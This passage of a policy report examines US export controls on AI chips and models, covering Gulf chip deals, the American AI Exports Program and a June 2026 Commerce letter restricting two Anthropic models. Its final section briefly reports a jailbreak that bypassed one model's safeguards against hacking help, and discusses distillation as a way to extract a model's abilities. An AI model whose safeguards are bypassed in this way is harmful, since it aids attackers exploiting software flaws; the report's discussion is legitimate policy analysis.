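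The November 2026 repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule then made it unclear whether exporting the most powerful chips to the UAE still requires a license. BIS had based that requirement on the 2025 rule's worldwide requirement, which it has now deleted. For weaker advanced chips, it had named the UAE in the regulation itself. BIS's summary of the November rule lists five new destinations that need chip licenses, and the UAE is not one of them. Read alone, that list would let an unapproved Emirati company import the most powerful chips without a license while needing one for weaker chips. BIS can hardly have intended this, and it described the five as additions to "the current license requirements", which suggests that it meant the UAE's to continue.

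Saudi Arabia received no such upgrade in the July rule. The country was in Group D:4, and BIS restored the older chip license requirement for that group in November, so Humain still depends on licenses and any conditions they contain.

### The published security terms

The table lists the security and reporting terms that officials or Microsoft have made public for the two countries.

| Date | Where the term appears | Term |
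|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Commerce's summary of the UAE framework | The campus must meet "robust US security standards"; a working group will "implement, monitor and assess progress" |
| May 2025 | Commerce's announcement of the campus | The UAE will take "stringent measures to prevent diversion"; both governments will strengthen customer checks; capacity is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" |
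| May 2025 | White House statement | The UAE will "further align their national security regulations with the United States" |
| September 2025 | Microsoft's account of its licenses | "updated and stringent technology safeguards" |
| November 2025 | Commerce's statement on G42 and Humain | "rigorous security and reporting requirements"; BIS will "monitor compliance on an ongoing basis" |
| March 2026 | US statement at the working group's first meeting | Continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" |
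| July 2026 | BIS rule on the UAE | All end users must have approval; controls on prohibited uses and users in Part 744 still apply |

None of these terms mentions model weights, and most concern diversion. Words like "security standards" could cover protecting weights from theft, but whether the deals require this depends largely on unpublished text.

The details appear to have come later than the announcements. In November 2025 Commerce said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which implies that they were still under discussion. People familiar with the approvals would not describe the conditions to Bloomberg, according to Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a four-paragraph summary, promised a working group within 30 days. The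 group held its first interagency meeting on March 26, 2026, ten months after the agreement, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

The companies have described their own arrangements in somewhat more detail. In 2024, after consulting both governments, Microsoft and G42 signed the binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which requires them to meet or exceed US standards. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. Despite its title, the agreement is a contract between two private companies, so the US government may have no direct power to enforce it.

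G42 relies on a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment for the chips it received permission in November 2025 to buy. G42's release, published in AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, describes the system as approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. The Next Web reported that G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers in February 2026. *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, from the promotional site UAE Preferred, calls G42's framework "gold-standard" and describes it as building safeguards into the computing architecture. This sounds more demanding than a promise to obey the law, but there is no published standard to measure it against.

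### Allies and Pax Silica

The United States has asked much less of its closest allies. In the fall of 2025 it signed nonbinding memoranda, called Technology Prosperity Deals, with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, in which the governments promised to cooperate on research, AI standards and technology exports. While BIS was not enforcing the 2025 rule, companies in those countries could already buy advanced American chips without a license, so the United States could not make approval conditional on security terms. A data center in Tokyo might still be better protected than one in Abu Dhabi, but for reasons other than American license conditions.

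Pax Silica is a wider arrangement that the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members share a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The UAE joined at the beginning of 2026, and its embassy presented membership as a commitment to "trust and resilient global partnerships". Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State who leads the initiative, later announced a Pax Silica Investor Consortium.

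Membership in Pax Silica does not settle a country's export status. The UAE had been a member for about six months when BIS moved it out of Group D:4. Singapore also signed the declaration, but in November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries because of diversion risks.

### Published conditions for sales to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its conditions for one politically difficult sale, that of advanced chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of license applications for chips going to China and Macau if they had a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. An exporter had to show that American customers had enough supply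 and that production for China would not take manufacturing capacity away from them. Its sales of a product to China could not exceed half of its American sales of that product, measured in total computing power. The Chinese buyer needed adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. BIS could still add confidential conditions to an individual license. But the basic terms for China, a country under a US arms embargo, were public in the Federal Register, while the terms Humain had agreed to in Saudi Arabia were not public.

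### Leverage and speed

Supporters of deals point to the concessions the United States can obtain from a particular buyer. G42 removed Huawei equipment to secure Microsoft's investment in 2024, later installed monitoring to American specifications, and has considered giving up majority ownership to keep its supply of chips. A general rule could have required the equipment removal and the monitoring, and the 2025 rule did ask validated companies to end their dependence on Chinese networking gear. But a general rule would be very unlikely to lead a company to consider giving up majority ownership. After the July rule, BIS still has some power over the UAE. It can remove companies from the approved list, let G42's approval expire, or downgrade the country's status, which it threatened in November to do to countries that tolerate evasion.

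However, the United States has the most leverage before the chips arrive. The July rule gave G42 nine months of license-free purchases without a published limit, and a threat to stop future sales does little about chips already running. The Huawei example is also weaker evidence for the newer deals than it looks, because G42 made that concession under the Biden administration, when BIS was licensing chips for the UAE case by case and no large bilateral framework existed.

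Negotiated deals can be quick, though the record is mixed. Microsoft received its new licenses four months after the May 2025 framework, and G42 received its authorization after six. Nobody knows how long BIS would have taken to grant validated status under the 2025 rule. Since July 2026, it has been possible for companies seeking approval in the UAE to get a decision within 30 days. The process is faster partly because it involves fewer departments, which also means fewer chances to raise a security objection.

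One approval can also make later ones easier to obtain. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a Microsoft executive predicted that the company's work on cybersecurity and physical security would help other American firms, and possibly G42, obtain licenses. G42 received approval within weeks. Soliman's memo for the Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), likewise lists regulatory precedent among the benefits of the November approvals, which it places within a broader policy of "Compute Diplomacy". However, only the parties and the government can read the terms, which makes the precedent less useful to other companies.

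### Secrecy and verification

Confidential terms also make it hard for anyone outside government to judge whether a deal is strict. Officials can reasonably defend the confidentiality on the grounds that a license may describe a particular building's layout and defenses, and that relevant members of Congress can ask for it. But BIS published nineteen paragraphs of conditions in 2025 without revealing how any one data center was defended, and it could likewise publish a common minimum for the Gulf licenses while keeping only the site-specific details secret.

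David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in July 2025 that the government could easily check compliance. He told an audience in Pennsylvania that fears of smuggling were "blown wildly out of proportion" (The National, 2025). A modern server rack is about 2.4 meters tall and weighs around 1,600 kilograms, so in his view an inspector could visit a data center and "count the racks".

Physical inspection works well against the theft of whole racks, but inspectors learn much less about who has been using the chips remotely, and almost nothing about whether someone has copied a model. A terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief could also send the data out over a network. To check for copying, officials would need access logs and limits on outgoing data, like those BIS specified in the 2025 rule.

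### Unequal treatment and investment

The deals treat similar companies differently. Under the 2025 rule, a German or Japanese cloud company could have used the same security-based exception as an American one to receive weights in Abu Dhabi. The July 2026 list for the UAE includes eight American companies and none from an allied country, so a German company that wants to receive chips there without a license must apply, as must any American company that BIS left off the list. Humain and G42 received identical allowances in November 2025, but eight months later G42 could buy without a license and Humain could not.

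Defenders of country-by-country agreements can reply that the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule also treated countries unequally, and that its tiers would have been slow to change. A single BIS rule moved the UAE from a country of missile concern to a close partner. BIS's reasons included the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its export control system, and its role in Operation Epic Fury during the war with Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the change mainly as thanks for that help. Rewarding a military partner may be good foreign policy, but wartime help does not make the partner's data centers more secure.

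A stronger objection is that Emirati investment influenced access to chips. A timeline by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee placed the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule next to a fast-track program for foreign investors that Emirati officials had welcomed. The staff wrote that the rescission let the UAE receive three or four times as many chips. This overstates its effect, because the rescission removed the planned caps but left the older license requirement for the UAE in force, and the chips came through later approvals. Still, the link between investment and access does not rest only on timing. When BIS loosened controls in July 2026, it cited Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States among the country's merits.

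Investment terms can have some security value. If the UAE keeps its promise to finance American data centers as large as its own, that would limit how far computing power shifts abroad. The 2025 rule's limits on where validated companies could keep their chips had a similar aim. But the UAE's commitment covers only money and construction, so it does nothing to protect models stored on servers in the UAE.

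## The American AI Exports Program

Through the American AI Exports Program, the Commerce Department selects groups of American companies, then endorses their AI packages and promotes those packages to foreign governments and businesses. In the Gulf, by contrast, the US government negotiated with particular buyers. President Trump created the program in July 2025, two months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and Commerce named the first 33 packages in November 2026. Companies in the program still need export licenses where regulations require them. Commerce asked applicants to describe how they would protect their AI systems but set no minimum standard.

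### The order of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Its stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce to set up a program within 90 days, invite proposals from consortia of companies, and select some of the proposals as priority export packages.

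Each proposal had to offer a "full-stack" package covering the five layers listed in the order: hardware, including chips, data center storage, networking and cloud services; systems for preparing and labeling data; AI models; measures to secure those models; and applications for fields such as medicine or farming. Applicants also had to name target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal help they wanted, and comply with export controls.

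Commerce chooses the packages in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a separate committee chaired by the Secretary of State, coordinates the financing. The order identifies the financing tools by citing the laws that authorize three agencies to use them. The Export-Import Bank can lend money to foreign buyers of American goods, or guarantee a commercial loan and repay the lender if the buyer defaults. The US International Development Finance Corporation can buy shares in a project, share its financing or insure it against political risks such as seizure by a foreign government. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for technical assistance and feasibility studies.

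Agencies have to carry out the order within their existing budgets and legal powers. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court.

### From the order to the first 33 packages

On October 21, 2025, the last of the 90 days, Commerce announced that it was implementing the program, according to *Press Releases* from the International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce agency that promotes exports. BIS, which restricts exports, is also part of Commerce.

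The ITA began by publishing a request for public comment in the Federal Register that month. The request's 28 questions covered which countries to prioritize, whether foreign companies should be able to join, and what kinds of federal support would help most. Commerce also asked what "requirements or conditions beyond those already required by law" consortia should meet to receive federal support. This gave it an opportunity to tie loans or diplomatic help to security conditions. None of the questions concerned the theft of model weights. Commerce extended the comment period at industry's request and received 238 comments.

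In March 2026 the International Trade Administration (ITA) announced that it would accept proposals from April 1, more than eight months after the order. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and occasional confusion in the rollout. The window closed on June 30, and the ITA's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reported 78 applications.

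Commerce had planned to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and then decide within 60 calendar days. On that timetable, a company that filed a complete application on the last day would have had an answer by about September 19. Commerce announced on November 16 that it had chosen 33 consortia. These were only its first selections, so some of the other 45 applications may still be under review.

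Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, with several leading more than one. The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

All of these are "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that offer a complete package without a particular buyer in mind. The program's website also describes "on-demand" consortia, which companies form for a specific deal and which need to supply only the layers that deal calls for. Commerce said in November that it would open applications for on-demand consortia on November 30.

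### The official change from "AI" to "SI"

By November the program was called the American SI Exports Program. President Trump's Executive Order 14434 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in US government documents. The International Trade Administration (ITA) still used "AI" in its July statement on the 78 applications. The office that receives proposals was called the National AI Center in April and is now the National SI Center (ITA, *National SI Center*, 2026).

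The new term can be misleading because AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, while the government now uses it in documents for ordinary AI products and the equipment that runs them. In its November rule, BIS used "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" for what it had previously called AI chips, but kept the old name for the AI Diffusion Rule, which it was repealing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) concerns a government-to-government agreement on chip exports, which is separate from the consortia.

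The program's five layers stayed the same. Anyone searching for its documents has to use both terms.

### Who may join a consortium

Commerce set out the membership rules in April with the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium can have any number of members, with any legal structure or none. The company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value must be a member. One company can cover several layers and belong to several consortia.

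Each consortium has an "anchor member" that submits the proposal and deals with Commerce. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and experience selling abroad. The American subsidiary of a foreign group cannot be an anchor.

Other members can be foreign, within limits that depend on the layer. The strictest limits apply to companies tied to a "country of concern", a term from the defense authorization act for 2026 that includes China. In general, a company has such ties if it is incorporated or has its main place of business in one of these countries, or if the country's government, companies or nationals hold a majority stake in it.

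| Layer | Limits on suppliers |
|---|---|
| Hardware, storage, networking and cloud services | Commerce presumes that the package has enough American content if at least 51% of this layer's value is American |
| Data systems | Members must have no ties to a country of concern |
| AI models | The model's owner must be at least 51% American-owned and American-controlled, with looser rules for open-weight models |
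| Cybersecurity | Members must have no ties to a country of concern |
| Applications | Members must have no ties to a country of concern |

For the hardware test, American content means the value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. A package with $100 million in the hardware layer would need $51 million of American content. That could be hard to reach with the most advanced AI chips, since factories in Taiwan make most of them and it is unclear how much of the value of an American chip design would count. However, an applicant need only make "reasonable efforts" to show that it meets the 51% figure, and Commerce can select a package that falls short.

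The rules on Chinese hardware are less clear. A consortium may not have members, subcontractors or local partners with ties to a country of concern, yet applicants must disclose any hardware-layer products that come from companies with such ties. This most likely means that a Chinese firm cannot take part, but a Chinese-made component bought from an outside supplier does not automatically disqualify the package.

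A package can include a foreign-owned open-weight model if a qualifying American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. An American cloud company could therefore build a package around an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. It could not use one from the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Alibaba, even though anyone can download those models and run them on American servers.

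Commerce can make an exception for a "National Champion Enterprise", a foreign company that is the main hardware supplier or provides the AI models in a package for its home country. G42, for example, could in principle be the main hardware supplier in a package for the United Arab Emirates, but not in one for Kenya. The Secretary of Commerce must find that including the company serves the US national interest.

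The AI Diffusion Rule favored companies from its listed countries, but under these rules an Indian company can join the exports program on the same terms as a British one. Applicants must explain in general terms who will own and operate the infrastructure, though Commerce did not require the owner or operator to be American or from an allied country.

### How Commerce chooses

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether each eligible proposal is in the national interest. Commerce said it would consider whether the proposal complies with the program's requirements, whether it could advance the goals of the executive order, how it affects national security, and how its cybersecurity compares with American standards. It gave these factors no fixed weights and set no limit on the number of packages.

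Applicants had to identify at least one target country or region and the foreign competitors there. Commerce said a proposal would generally be stronger if buyers in the target market were choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and if US government involvement could affect their decision. But it said it could select a package for any market, and it did not publish a list of preferred countries.

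### What a selected consortium receives

Commerce puts each selected package on a public "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. If officials judge it to be in the US interest, Commerce then gives the companies one or more kinds of help: introductions to foreign officials and advocacy for a particular deal, a place at program events, priority review of export license applications, and priority in passing financing requests to other agencies.

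If Kenya's education ministry wanted a data center running an American model, a commercial officer at the US embassy would show it several packages from the menu and introduce it to one of the consortia. If a Chinese company were also bidding, American officials could lobby the Kenyan government on the consortium's behalf. The ministry wouldn't have to buy the full stack. It could take the chips and the model and use a Kenyan company's applications.

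If the chips need an export license, the exporter applies to BIS as usual. The American AI Exports Program's *Accelerating American AI across the world* promises "prioritized processing" of these applications, which can shorten the wait. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can still object or ask for conditions. If the ministry needs a loan, Commerce can send the request to the Export-Import Bank, which applies its own credit standards. BIS could refuse the license, the bank could refuse the loan, or the ministry could choose the Chinese bid.

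A consortium selected for the program must still obtain any export license required to ship controlled chips. Commerce wrote in the notice that selection does not "guarantee the approval of an export license or other authorization", and that every resulting transaction must comply with the EAR and the conditions of any license.

Priority review helps a consortium only if its export needs a license, which depends on the item and the destination. Since the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, no entry on the control list has covered model weights as such, so the usual reason to apply for a license is the chips. That day, BIS began requiring licenses for chip exports to several countries, including Malaysia, with an exemption for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. A faster review could help a consortium selling chips to a Malaysian buyer. Priority also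 becomes less valuable as more companies receive it. Some of the 19 lead companies are among the largest American technology exporters, and if many of their applications receive priority, smaller exporters outside the program may wait longer.

### What applicants had to write about security

Every package must include cybersecurity because it is one of the five layers. In the April notice, Commerce asked each anchor member to describe the "privacy and security measures" in its package. The applicant also had to say which US standards its protections would satisfy, though it could instead name a similar framework that suited the buyer's country.

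Commerce said it would consider whether proposals produced results consistent with American standards, and gave two examples from NIST. The Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing security risks, which organizations decide how fully to implement. Special Publication 800-53B sorts the controls in the NIST 800-53 catalogue into baselines for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Commerce did not specify which baseline a package should meet.

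Commerce asks applicants to describe their security protections and weighs the description along with everything else. An applicant could propose strong protection, and a proposal with weak security might lose for that reason. But Commerce did not set a security standard that every selected package must meet, and it allowed applicants to use a foreign framework in place of an American one.

For the AI Diffusion Rule's host conditions, BIS drew on the same NIST catalogue, but it set the security level a host had to reach and added protections specifically for model weights. In the April notice, by contrast, Commerce mentioned model weights only to explain which open-weight models were eligible. It did not ask how a consortium would stop someone from copying a closed model from a foreign data center.

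The notice also requires no inspections or security reports after selection, and it sets no penalty for a consortium whose protections turn out to be weaker than it described. Lying in a proposal could be a crime under the general law on false statements to federal agencies. But a company that described its plans honestly and later cut back on security would not break any rule in the notice.

A description in a consortium's proposal could still become binding if the foreign buyer wrote it into the contract, BIS made it a condition of a chip license, or the Export-Import Bank added it to the terms of a loan. The duty would then come from that document and bind only the parties to it. Commerce promised to keep properly marked business information confidential, so outsiders may never see what a consortium proposed.

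The AI Action Plan, which the White House published alongside the order, was more demanding than the rules for the first round. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, quotes the plan's call for agencies to facilitate deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The government did not set such requirements in the first-round rules, but it could still do so when it supports a particular deal.

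### Salesforce's package

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and running offices, leads one of the 33 consortia. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes what its package contains:

| Layer | What the package uses |
|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud services | Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system, running on American infrastructure |
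| Data systems | Informatica, which manages data and controls how customers use it |
| AI models | Salesforce's xGen models and models from other developers |
| Applications | Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that carry out tasks for an organization |

The package comes largely from one corporate group, since Salesforce bought Informatica in 2025. The program allows this because a single member can supply several layers, so a "consortium" can be a smaller arrangement than the word suggests.

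A foreign government could use this package without any closed model leaving the United States. If an agent in Agentforce sends its requests to another company's model through an API, the model can stay on a server in Virginia while the customer's staff work in Nairobi. Under the reasoning BIS has used since 2009, the developer exports nothing when the customer only uses the model remotely. If the customer insisted on keeping all its data and computing in its own country, the supplier might have to install a model there, which would put the weights in a foreign data center. Both arrangements fit the program's definition of a full-stack package, so the number of packages offered doesn't indicate how many American models will end up on foreign servers.

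### Sales so far

The White House announced the program's most concrete results on November 18, 2026, two days after Commerce named the packages. The results came from President Trump's state visit to the Philippines and a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in Manila. Stan (2026) found in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that several of the announced technology items were intentions, offers or negotiations rather than signed contracts.

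The Philippines agreed to work with the United States on supplying its "sovereign cloud" through the program. A sovereign cloud is a computing service that a government can keep under its own laws and control, usually inside the country. In Malaysia, President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim announced that an American consortium would build one for the Malaysian government, but the White House did not name the consortium. Brunei's state telecommunications company, Unified National Networks, intends to award the contract for a nearly $1 billion data center that American vendors would help build.

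The Philippine defense department also announced a $37 million contract with an unnamed American firm for AI support of its missions. It committed another $63 million to a project with American companies to modernize its defense cloud. These commitments are firmer than the other items, but the White House did not connect either one to a package on the menu. Deals and investments from the same trip totaled just over $17 billion, including Philippine Airlines' $12 billion agreement to buy up to 20 Boeing aircraft.

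None of these announcements is a signed sale by a named consortium. The consortia had been available for only two days, and governments take months or years to buy a data center, so the lack of sales is little evidence that the program is failing. As of early December, the program's record consists mainly of the 33 selections and some promising negotiations.

A government that wants its sovereign cloud to run AI even if the connection to the United States fails will need the model's weights on its own territory. Theft of the weights is not a concern with an open-weight model, because anyone can already download it. The developer of a closed model would have to decide how far to trust the local operator, with little guidance from the program's rules.

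### Would companies make these deals anyway?

The government's case for the program is both commercial and strategic. William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the International Trade Administration, said in the agency's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. He also expected the program to support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure uses American technology and standards. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an outside supporter, called the program a strong opportunity for the United States "to cement its lead over China" in its public comment, *American AI Exports Program* (2025).

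The argument for the program is reasonable. A government that builds its schools' or hospitals' software around one supplier's AI will find it expensive to switch, so the first supplier has a lasting advantage. Chinese companies can offer state-backed financing and combine AI with telecommunications equipment. An American chipmaker, cloud company and model developer might each have a better product and still lose to a single Chinese bid that covers everything.

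Critics of the program accept much of that argument. In *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in Just Security before the June deadline, Winter-Levy and Tawil agreed that China could gain a lasting position in Southeast Asia and Latin America, as it had with 5G networks. But they doubted that the program would prevent this, and thought it risked "mostly claiming credit for deals U.S. firms were going to close anyway".

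They test for what economists call additionality, which is whether government support changes the outcome. If a company would have sold the same data center to the same buyer without help, the support achieved nothing, however large the sale. They pointed out that the first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close American ally with a strong technology industry and established relationships with American suppliers. Such a buyer needs little persuading to choose American technology.

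Winter-Levy and Tawil traced the problem to the April notice. Commerce had not listed priority countries or defined the national interest, and it had explained its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words, so companies had to work out for themselves which markets the government cared about. Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted Commerce to publish a list of priority markets and ask each applicant to identify the specific obstacle blocking a deal. Commerce had asked only what kinds of federal support would be useful, which a company can answer even if nothing is blocking a deal.

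The November announcements partly answer the critics' concern about markets, since Malaysia and Brunei are much closer than South Korea to the contested countries they had in mind. There is weaker evidence that the program supports exports that would not have happened without it. Salesforce reports that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, and foreign ministries already know Microsoft and IBM. These companies may still need help with a particular license or a hesitant government, but their selection does not show that they do.

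How much this matters depends on the kind of support. Putting an unnecessary package on a menu costs the government very little, especially when there is no limit on the number of packages. But an unnecessary subsidized loan uses money that could have gone to a project that needed it. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledged that the deals that most need government support are also the most likely to be bad investments.

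They also warned that the government's involvement could put buyers off. France hosted its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud but switched to a French supplier after years of controversy over possible American access to the data. A package with an official American endorsement could provoke the same reaction. Commerce's exception for national champions may help because it lets a local company supply the models or most of the hardware, but Commerce reserved it for exceptional cases.

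The critics had more hope for the on-demand consortia, where a specific deal would make it easier to see whether anyone needed the government's help. They also proposed making federal support conditional on basic safeguards, including customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. Commerce had asked about extra conditions in October 2025 but left them out of the April notice. In the on-demand round, it could negotiate them for a known buyer and data center before offering a loan or sending officials to lobby for the sale.

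## The June 2026 license requirement for two Anthropic models

The exports program and the Gulf deals were ways of selling American AI abroad, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, from providing two of its models to foreigners without a license. BIS was not enforcing any general control on model weights at the time, so Commerce imposed the requirement in a letter to the company. The requirement lasted 18 days. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

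### The models and the warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, with filters that block requests for potentially harmful hacking help. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing.

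Commerce acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had a general concern that foreign users could bypass those safeguards and use the model to find and exploit software flaws.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic handled it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), summarizes the account of David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, who said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness". Amazon is an unlikely source of a false alarm because it is a major investor in Anthropic and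 supplies it with computing power.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company later tested other models on the one case in which Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw. All of them could do the same, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic stood to gain from that result. But it also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, had examined both the original and later safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that CAISI assessed such risks for Commerce. If both statements are right, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the letter, although strong safeguards can still have a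 flaw.

### The letter of June 12

BIS can require a license by adding a product to its public control list, or by writing privately to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular product. Lawyers call this private notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, with no published rule or public comments. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China as recently as 2025.

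Anthropic received its letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the main instruction: "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

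The requirement applied to sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a "foreign person" in the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's usual online portal. The requirement would stay in force until BIS sent another letter.

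A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The letter therefore applied to customers in Paris, a French student in Ohio, and foreign engineers on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Checking each customer's passport would not have been enough either, because many companies build a model into their own software, and their employees can use it without logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a foreign employee could reach a restricted model through a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent.

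### Weights, remote use or both

Commerce applied the letter to both the models' weights and remote use of the models. The letter named the models rather than their weights, but sending a model abroad means sending its weights, so copying Fable 5 to a server in Frankfurt clearly required a license.

The license requirement was novel because it covered remote use. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown interprets the letter as treating API access as a "release" of the model. Commerce's next letter, two weeks later, supports that interpretation because it exempted foreign employees of approved American organizations. Most of those employees would only have sent questions to Mythos 5 and read its answers, so they would not have needed an exemption if Commerce had thought export controls did not cover such use.

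The license requirement is hard to reconcile with BIS's position since 2009 that a person who uses software on a remote computer has not received an export. Mayer Brown notes that the three BIS opinions behind that position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on the bureau's website.

The letter was also stricter than the 2025 rule, which placed no new restrictions on API access and would have let a qualifying German company receive a model's weights without applying for a license. Under the letter, a German programmer could not use Fable 5 even to check a line of code. The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from access, which the rule would not have done.

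ECCN 4E091, the 2025 entry for model weights, was still in the regulations in June 2026, and BIS could in principle have announced that it would start enforcing the entry. But Fable 5's customers never received the model's weights, so enforcement would not have restricted them.

### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

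Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person. Section 744.22 deals with particular countries and users, and ordinary Canadian civilians, for example, fall into neither category.

The interim-controls provision has no such geographical limit, so Commerce may have needed it to justify the letter's worldwide reach. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the procedure that goes with the provision. According to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they understood the law to require public notice and interagency consultation before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that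 there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony describes how BIS uses these letters in general and does not settle what the interim-controls provision requires.

Both authorities also require an export. A foreigner's use of a model inside the United States counts as one only if it "releases" controlled technology to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such use probably does not. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who questions Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

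Commerce could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities without seeing the weights. In "distillation", a developer asks one model a huge number of questions and trains another on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export. Distillation may be easier than reverse engineering a program, but the comparison suggests that the possibility of extraction is not enough to make access to a model an export.

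Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that an individual answer could be controlled "technology" if it contained information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory would avoid the difficulty about release, since the user receives the answer. It fits a request for attack code much better than a request to translate a recipe, but the letter covered both.

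Rozenshtein called the government's legal case plausible, but he was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He considered the weights the clearest target for export controls and doubted that remote use counted as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought BIS lacked that power.

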